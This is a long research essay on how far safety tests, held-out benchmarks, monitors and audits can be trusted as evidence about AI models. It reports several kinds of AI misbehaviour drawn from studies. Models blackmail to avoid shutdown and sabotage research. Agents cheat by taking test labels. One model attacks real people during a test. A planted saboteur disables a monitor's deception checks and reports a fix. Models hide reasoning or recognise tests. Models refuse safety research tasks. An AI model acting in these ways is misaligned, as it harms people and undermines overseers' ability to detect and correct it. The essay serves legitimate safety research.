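Screening applies some optimization pressure. A standard measure of this pressure, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses, is the *KL divergence*, which compares how likely each outcome is before and after optimization. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the factor by which optimization made each outcome more likely, then averaging over the outcomes that optimization produces. With base 2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and one bit corresponds to a doubling in likelihood.

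If 18% of models pass the screening test, rejecting the others makes each passing model 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times as likely as before. The optimization pressure is therefore log₂ 5.6, or about 2.5 bits.

A developer might instead train n models and keep the one with the highest score. This applies at most log₂ n bits of selection, which is 3 bits for eight models and about 10 for a thousand, because the chosen model can have a given trait only if at least one candidate has it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single candidate. So if one model in a million has learned to recognise the test and behave well only there, choosing among eight models raises the chance of getting such a model to at most eight in a million.

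Training, unlike screening, can adjust a model step by step until it becomes one that nobody would ever find by drawing models at random. This seems to be the strongest argument for screening, because it holds even if we know nothing about how models game tests. But screening gives this protection only against rare kinds of model. In the original example, 9% of all candidates are misaligned models that pass, so one can turn up without any search for it.

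Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a slightly tighter limit for choosing the best of n. The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For eight candidates, this limit is about 1.7 bits. Other researchers had treated the formula as exact, but the true divergence can be much lower. If a process has only two equally likely outcomes, always getting the better one takes one bit, however many candidates there are.

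When OpenAI trained language models by reinforcement learning against a proxy for human preferences, in tasks such as summarizing text, it could usually move a model about 10 nats of KL divergence from the original before the true objective started to get worse. Choosing the best of n answers would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. Those candidates were single answers, which take very little compute to produce, whereas nobody can train 60,000 frontier models and keep one. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI warns that not all nats are equal, and 10 nats of optimization on a summary may do quite different damage from 10 nats on a whole model.

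These limits apply to a developer who draws from a fixed list of ideas and learns nothing from the results. Real developers look at why a model failed and try something different next time, so they can optimize for the test without ever training a model on it. Some of their changes will make models better aligned, but others will only make them better at passing. Suppose that after several rounds half of all misaligned models pass, up from 10%, while the base rate of aligned models is unchanged. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a passing model's chance of being aligned falls from 50% to about 17%. Getting back to 50% would require a base rate of about 36%.

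### Asking the same test many questions

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with held-out data sets, or *holdouts*. A holdout gives an unbiased estimate the first time researchers use it. Later estimates can become unreliable if researchers use earlier results from the same holdout to decide what to try next, which is called *adaptive* reuse.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 programs that answer at random. They will all score close to 50%, and the luckiest will get about 54%. The developer could report that score, but could get a higher one by reversing every answer of the programs that scored below half and then letting all 100 vote on each question. The vote would score about 60%, although it would still be right only half the time on new questions. With 1,000 random programs, the luckiest would score about 55% and the vote about 79%.

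Only the final vote depends on earlier results, but that dependence is enough to cause the difference. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule. If researchers choose k models without looking at the results on a test with n cases, the errors in the scores are at most about √(log k / n). If they use earlier results to choose later models, the error can be as large as about √(k / n). Testing a hundred times as many models therefore adds only a little error when the choices ignore the results, but can multiply the error by ten when they depend on them.

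Dwork, Feldman and colleagues found in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that giving less exact answers avoids most of this damage. Their methods add a little random noise to each result, so researchers learn the general pattern but not the quirks of particular test cases. The same group presented a practical version, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Researchers never see the holdout. They submit a result from their training data, and the program compares it with the holdout result. If the two are close, the program only confirms the submitted result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added.

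A simpler method in the 2015 paper is to answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy is above some level. Twenty such answers can come out in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways. If the chance of a badly misleading result is one in a billion for any plan fixed in advance, it is at most about one in a thousand for researchers who have seen all twenty answers. An outside body that held a safety test could likewise tell a developer only whether a model had passed, and not its score or which items it failed.

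This mathematics assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases people care about. It guards against overfitting to the particular items on a test, but not against gaps in what the test covers. If a developer learned that evasive models do well on MASK, the honesty test, and began to favour them, those models would get the same inflated scores on a new set of MASK items.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

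The most popular tests in machine learning have remained useful after years of reuse, which suggests that the worst case is not typical. Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, and the newer models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests, lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the models had overfitted to the old tests.

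Competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model, allow a cleaner comparison. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test set throughout the competition, but scores on a second, hidden part decide the winner. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data leads to overfitting. But Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found little sign of it in the 120 competitions they examined in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Even among the best entries, the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

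Part of the explanation is that researchers, unlike the developer with the random programs, try variations on methods that already work, so their models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Testing a hundred similar models therefore reveals much less about a test set than testing a hundred unrelated ones.

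The most direct comparison of selection with training comes from Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 small models with different *hyperparameters*, the settings that control training, such as how large each adjustment is. They then compared the scores from choosing settings on the test set with those from choosing on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the variation between runs, and on CIFAR-10 it made no difference in 48% of runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. When they trained directly on the test data as a check, every type of model scored between 98.9% and 100%.

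That is roughly what we would expect from the argument for screening. However, in each search of the main experiment, the researchers tried only 30 randomly drawn settings and did not use earlier results to choose later ones. The experiment therefore tests mild selection, and is weaker evidence about what happens when a team spends months studying its failures.

Safety tests will probably hold up less well than image tests, for several reasons. The Kaggle competitions whose tests did not hold up mostly had very small test sets. One had only 90 public test cases, and another had about 4,000, all brain recordings from the same seven people. A safety test with thousands of prompts written from seven basic scenarios would have the same weakness.

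A stable ranking is also less useful for safety. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that model rankings carry over from one test set to another much better than scores do. A ranking is enough to choose the best image classifier, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it lies, even if it lies less than other models.

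The same essay warns that even the rankings may not hold for language models, because these train on huge amounts of internet text and nobody knows how much of it resembles the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) supports this warning. It tested models on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had no post-training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. The reassuring studies of selection do not apply here, because the test was in the training data. A developer who meant only to screen with a test may have unknowingly trained on it.

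### Dividing proxies between training and testing

A developer has to train on some proxies, since human ratings and a judge model's verdicts are both proxies for good behaviour. The developer therefore has to choose which proxies to train on and which to hold back.

People who want to train on more of the proxies argue that a model may never learn to behave well in serious situations if its developers avoid training on anything similar. They also think a varied enough set of proxies would be hard to game, because a trick that worked on one would show up on another, and that being aligned might eventually become the easiest way to satisfy all of them. Their opponents answer that any misbehaviour left after such training will be the kind that none of the proxies can detect, and that without a held-out test nobody would know how much of it there was.

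Both can be right, and a made-up example shows why dividing tests between training and screening is attractive. Suppose a developer has two independent tests, each as good as the one in the original example. Suppose also that training on one raises the base rate from 10% to 30%, training on both raises it to 40%, and every model passes a test it has trained on.

| Method | Base rate | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Runs per pass |
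|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with both tests | 10% | 90% | 11.1 |
| Train on one, screen with the other | 30% | 79% | 2.9 |
| Train on both | 40% | 40% | 1 |

Screening with both tests gives the best model, but few companies would pay for eleven runs. Training on one test and screening with the other gives a nearly as good result for about a quarter of the cost. It is also fairly safe if the developer overestimates how much training helps. Even if training on the first test did not improve the base rate at all, screening with the second would still raise the chance to 50%.

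This depends on the tests failing in different ways. If training on the first also taught half of the misaligned models to pass the second, the 79% would fall to 44%. Two questionnaires about honesty written by the same team would probably be a bad pair. A better pair might be a test of a model's answers and a *probe*, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Some researchers suggest that a developer could even train against one probe, if that probe stayed fixed, and then build a new one for evaluation. If the developer kept rebuilding the probe during training, the model might learn to represent deception in a form that no probe could easily detect.

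The reasoning trace is the first thing many researchers would keep out of training. Current models need to write out their thinking to carry out a complicated plan, so the trace is one of the few places where a developer might catch a model scheming. Penalizing bad thoughts in the trace could teach a model to leave them out of it. The bigger worry is that a company will start training on traces to fix an ordinary product fault and, without meaning to, lose its evidence about serious ones.

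A developer can also act on a bad result without training on it. Anthropic, for instance, removed the training environments that had rewarded guessing credentials, so it did not need to penalize each guess that a detector flagged. Fixing the cause gives the model less incentive to hide the behaviour, and the detector remains useful. This approach is still a kind of optimization, since the developer will keep the changes after which the detector stops flagging the behaviour, but each change needs a justification other than the score.

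### What "never optimized against" can mean

Taken literally, a promise never to optimize against a test would forbid a developer from rejecting a model that fails the test. The developer can instead promise to keep the optimization pressure low, and the arguments above give some idea of how.

Keeping the test items out of the training data and the score out of the reward removes by far the largest source of optimization pressure. The remaining pressure depends on how often the developer consults the test and how much each result reveals. A company that tests three finished models and releases one has applied at most 1.6 bits of selection. A company that runs the test every week for a year and keeps whatever changes improve the score has made 52 adaptive queries. Both companies might describe the test as held out, but outsiders could tell them apart if developers published how many times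 they had run a test, how many models had failed it, and what they changed after each failure.

There is no agreed number of queries after which a safety test stops being good evidence, and the worst-case formulas are too pessimistic to provide one. A cautious developer would replace the test well before the formulas required it, and sooner if its scores were rising faster than those on a test nobody had consulted. The developer could then add the old test to the training set, where it might still be useful.

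## What held-out evaluations of AI models have shown

Arguments for keeping safety tests out of training have so far relied largely on hypothetical numbers, but in May 2026 Anthropic published experimental results. Its researchers trained some models on scenarios like those in a test and others on quite different material, then compared the models using a separate audit.

### Two ways to lower the same score

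In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Claude from doing this. They measured the problem with three *honeypots*, test situations that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished the first stage of its training before Anthropic made the scenarios public, so its training data could not have included descriptions of them.

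The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI assistant with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on those, a total of about 30 million tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios were very similar to the test.

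Better reasoning in the examples helped much more. The researchers added an instruction to the prompt before generating the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted it before training. In these responses, the assistant still resisted the temptation, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice than simply to ignore the opportunity. The best instruction brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind brought it to about 1%.

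After training on these scenarios, the honeypot results alone suggested that the problem was almost solved, but misbehaviour did not fall on the held-out measures from Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. A model that behaves badly elsewhere can get nearly the same honeypot score as one that behaves well, so a good score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

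Anthropic had already released two models trained partly on such scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no training on those scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The researchers also tried data that hardly resembled the honeypots. In these conversations the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than the approvals. Claude suggests ways to speed up approvals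 but declines to name a threshold, since people who know the grid should make that decision.

Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall result for misbehaviour on an older version of the audit.

The unusual subject matter did not produce this gain by itself. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, not much better than the original 22%. Good explanations of why an action is right seem to have mattered more than the actions in the examples.

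Material even less like the test also helped. Training on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, examples of good conduct in one kind of story might do little to improve Claude's conduct in other kinds.

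### Whether the audit was still held out

The honeypots were in one sense a held-out test for the advice data, because the advice conversations did not resemble them. But the researchers compared many versions of their data by honeypot score, so they were also selecting for that score. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as their standard process, in which they try solutions that should "generalize well to a held out eval".

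Luck is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The researchers tried eight instructions for the honeypot-like scenarios. If all eight had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about 1.4 standard errors better than the average. For luck alone to turn 15% into 3%, the standard error would have to be more than 8 percentage points, which would mean fewer than 20 trials per model, too few to record a rate of 1%. The main risk of this selection was that the winning data would work only on situations like the honeypots, and the audit showed that it did.

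The audit was more independent. The researchers seem to have compared only a handful of experimental models on it, and its results differed from the honeypot results on which training had worked. If the same selection had distorted both sets of results, they would probably have matched.

Using the audit to choose between methods still weakens it slightly. A developer who chooses the advice data because of its audit result needs new scenarios to check that choice independently. Repeated use over several generations of models weakens the audit more. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4 found faults, the company changed its training in response, and later audits measured the outcome. Each round tends to remove the faults that the audit can find and may leave the others in place. The audit is therefore still held out from training, but it increasingly influences the people who design the training.

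A low rate of blackmail is also harder to interpret in later models, which may have been trained on descriptions of the published scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the current honeypots does not guarantee that it is safe in other situations.

Training directly on a test can still be reasonable when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a model vulnerable to one jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to ignore its rules. A test for that jailbreak covers nearly the whole problem, whereas blackmail in a fictional office came from a much broader fault.

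### Gains that carried over to hidden tests

An Anthropic project from August 2026 looks like a counterexample, because it optimized directly for test scores and the gains carried over. AI agents tried to repair ten faults in models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy, while some benchmarks stayed hidden from the agents. Working on one fault at a time, they searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a small model, tested it and tried again.

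Anthropic scored each method by the share of the "safety gap" that it closed, averaged over the benchmarks for that fault:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap. A model that started at 40 out of 100, for example, would have risen to 91, gaining 51 of the 60 missing points. Across the ten faults, the figure ranged from 26% to 96%. The agents optimized directly for these scores, since they could make more than 150 attempts in a single run and keep the best.

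Anthropic also rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities, and it forbade the agents from copying Claude's behaviour into the small model. Another AI agent read every proposed method before it ran.

Anthropic then checked the results in ways the agents had not optimized for. The best methods also worked on the hidden benchmarks and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

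These results probably differ from the honeypot experiment's because the checks were closer to the targets. A hidden benchmark for deception measures the same fault as the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, whereas the audit in *Teaching Claude Why* looked for misbehaviour in general after training on one kind of dilemma. The agents also had to improve several benchmarks at once, so gaming a single one would not have been enough. Petri's results are the most encouraging because its scenarios are less like a benchmark's fixed questions, but Anthropic notes that Petri is only a proxy for misbehaviour in real use.

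Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods for addressing deception that closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents. The comparison is less informative than it looks because both figures come from the benchmarks that the methods were meant to improve, and the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. Some of the agents' lead must come from their many attempts. Anthropic therefore treats the result mainly as a reason to have Claude find promising methods that people can refine.

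The hidden benchmarks were useful only while the agents could not get at the answers. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude sometimes cheated in research by taking test labels from a remote server or reporting only its best results. Anthropic had another model read about 1,600 transcripts from the project, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the model behind the agents still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. If later models reveal less, researchers would be less able to tell whether agents had seen the answers to a hidden test.

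Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Its best solution needed only about 2,000 training examples.

The near match may make Sonnet 5 look better than it is, because a company's normal training has to prevent many faults that no benchmark covers. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

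### Reasoning traces that reached the graders

A developer can also expose a held-out measure to training by accident. Many researchers want to keep reasoning traces away from the reward function, so that models have no reason to leave bad intentions out of them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that, because of a technical error, the reward function had access to the traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time.

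Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to graders in less than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. With Opus 4, Anthropic had apparently not made clear whether it wanted to keep the chain of thought from graders.

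Redwood suggests that somebody could have caught the large error by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of samples contain the trace, the chance that at least one of 100 does is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood proposes a different check that a program can run on a large scale. The program would alter only the trace in a recorded episode and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the large error would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors would have taken a couple of weeks.

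It is unclear how much damage the exposure did. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, guesses that Claude models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but he does not think these accidents are the main cause. Claude sometimes does part of its thinking in its answers, which graders are supposed to see, so ordinary training may also affect how it thinks in its reasoning trace. Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on traces, which limits how far the exposure undermines the report's conclusions.

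The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders away from the trace. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect such errors automatically, and a search of past training runs showed that some graders had seen the traces of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes.

OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence (RL is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards). OpenAI first compared graders that could see the trace with graders that could not, and found no clear difference in the rewards they gave. A score for how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's trace also stayed about the same through the affected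 stages of training. For a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found the score unaffected. Finally, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on traces in a set of experiments. The properties it measured did not change at any of the amounts of training it tried, and all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

This is good evidence against a large effect on the trace as a whole, but much weaker evidence against a small change in something rare and important. Redwood describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a hidden desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. That would be about 15 in every million episodes of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its trace stayed the same, and the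 average scores would hardly change.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss an effect of this size. Two graders that cannot see the trace, but have slightly different instructions, already disagree in some cases. If they disagree 3% of the time, nobody could pick out an extra 1% due to the trace. Total training is so large that even a very small share of it might be enough to teach the model something. OpenAI does not publish the total, for commercial reasons.

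A steady monitoring score is very likely if the exposure did nothing, but it is also quite likely if the model stopped mentioning one rare thing, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is close to 1. Redwood's reviewer nevertheless thinks the second is unlikely, and puts the chance that the exposure taught the models to hide something like a desire for power at perhaps 3%. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused, but said it would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, which gives some reason for trust.

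Training on one measure can weaken another, even if the second is kept away from the graders. In a small 2026 experiment, training a model against one monitor sometimes weakened other monitors that were not used in training. A developer who relies on a held-out measure therefore needs evidence that it still works on the finished model.

The trace may also become less informative simply because models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit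 for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more without writing anything down can also plan more without leaving a record, even if no grader has ever seen its trace.

### Models that recognize a test

A test held out of training can still give misleading results if the model realizes it is being tested. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

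Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure whether Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it thought it might be in a test, not just whether it considered the possibility. A judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a particular choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct for the ways it may have distorted the audit results.

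Models can also recognize a test without saying so in their traces. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Someone who counted only written mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen, even though the ability to recognize tests had improved.

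The usual fear is that models behave better when they recognize a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported evidence that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. Changing awareness directly is more informative than comparing transcripts in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

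peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler version of this experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work on a single task.

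They still suggest a problem with using tests to compare models. Fable 5.1 cheated about 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the extra line and more than seven times as often with it, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on how obvious the test is. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of honeypots but seemed to exploit weak graders about as often in other work. In some cases Fable 5.2 had described its solution inaccurately, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct accusations for errors.

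OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a model's awareness of being tested can lead developers to overestimate misbehaviour as well as underestimate it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study behind this warning. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

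In the test, the models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. When models correctly guessed that the purpose was to see whether they respected warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When models instead guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the real warnings for tricks and ignored them. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. The guesses may also have depended on the case, so wrong guesses may not have caused all the failures that accompanied them.

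More realistic tests help, but stronger models require still more realism. OpenAI finds that a setting which seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because stronger models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. This can happen even in simulations that developers build from real conversations. Redwood adds that training on honeypots could make models better at recognizing tests, particularly if the training examples and the tests come from the same process. That would be a further drawback of the first remedy in *Teaching Claude Why*.

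The earlier example of a test for misalignment shows how much awareness of being tested could matter. In it, 10% of models were misaligned, and the test was failed 30% of the time by misaligned models and 1% of the time by aligned ones. Suppose awareness affects only the misaligned models. They might misbehave about a fifth as often when they recognize a test, as Fable 5.2 did when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. In a much worse case, they might behave perfectly in 96% of tests and as before in the other 4%.

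| Effect of awareness on misaligned models | Share that fail | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 7.3% | 77% |
| Misbehave about a fifth as often | 6% | 9.5% | 41% |
| Behave perfectly in 96% of tests | 1.2% | 10.0% | 12% |

In the middle row, a pass barely changes the chance of misalignment, which started at 10%, but a failure is still informative. In the last row, even a failure is weak evidence of misalignment, because misaligned models fail hardly more often than aligned ones. Nothing so far suggests that real models are like those in the last row. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of attempts when the prompt told it about the benchmark.

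A security incident at AISI in July 2026 is a reason for caution about excusing a failure because the model thought nothing in the test was real. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software that others would use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

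Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do as much damage as one that doesn't care about them.

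## What audits and red-teaming add

Anyone who writes a fixed test has to decide in advance which behaviour to count. An *audit* is an open-ended investigation of a model, in which investigators decide what to look for as they learn and can follow up behaviour that nobody thought to count. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research tasks. A test that only counted sabotage would have scored all four models zero and missed the refusals.

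People who think human values can't be formalized have a good reason to prefer audits. If McDowell is right that no set of rules captures what a kind or honest person notices, a test built from rules will miss some of it, so someone who notices such things has to look at what the model did. Auditors can also revise their concepts when a model does something those concepts don't fit, an ability Spizzirri finds missing from a fixed specification.

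The same freedom makes audits hard to evaluate. Two teams may ask different questions about one model, and if neither finds anything, nobody knows what a third team would have found. Researchers have therefore planted faults in models and tested whether auditors could find them.

### The blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective concerned *reward models*, which score another model's answers during training. The first group invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

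The trained model also exploited errors outside those 47. The errors have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models give them high scores, so the researchers concluded that it had learned to pursue high reward-model scores in general. At first it readily admitted this. They therefore trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

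The auditing teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could study the model and a sample of its training data, and the fourth had no access to the data. After letting the teams investigate freely, the organizers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

All three teams with access to the data gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors. They had noticed odd behaviour in conversation, and the model had rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the breakthrough came when they found the very small part of the training data that described the errors. A team could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about reward models.

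The team without the data failed, but this is weak evidence by itself. With only four teams, a single failure would fall on that team one time in four even if the data made no difference. The way the other teams succeeded is better evidence that the data mattered. Their success is also a reason for caution because, as Anthropic acknowledges, there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

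A researcher on the fastest team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes using a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can try to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well, although the autoencoder had seemed to offer a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding.

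The tool did better when the investigators started from an odd answer, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. A search for similar text returned only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned errors in reward models. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that the features had caused the model to add the chocolate, which no one designing a fixed honesty test would have thought to check for.

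### Finding the saboteurs

A later experiment tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic. They made the saboteurs by instructing a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to damage the company's work, recording its responses, and training on those responses with the instruction removed. One saboteur learned from blatant sabotage, and the other two from attempts meant to be subtle, although some were not. None of the three was trained to evade an audit.

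Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for signs of misalignment. The saboteur disabled the program's checks for deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

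Coin tosses would get all five models right one time in 32, so five correct answers are not overwhelming evidence. The transcripts are more convincing, because Bowman found several clear examples of sabotage by each saboteur, even though two of them committed blatant sabotage in under 1% of ordinary coding tasks from Claude's users.

The automated part of the audit did much worse on its own. Its summary report and average scores singled out only the most blatant saboteur. The tool had almost always described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them.

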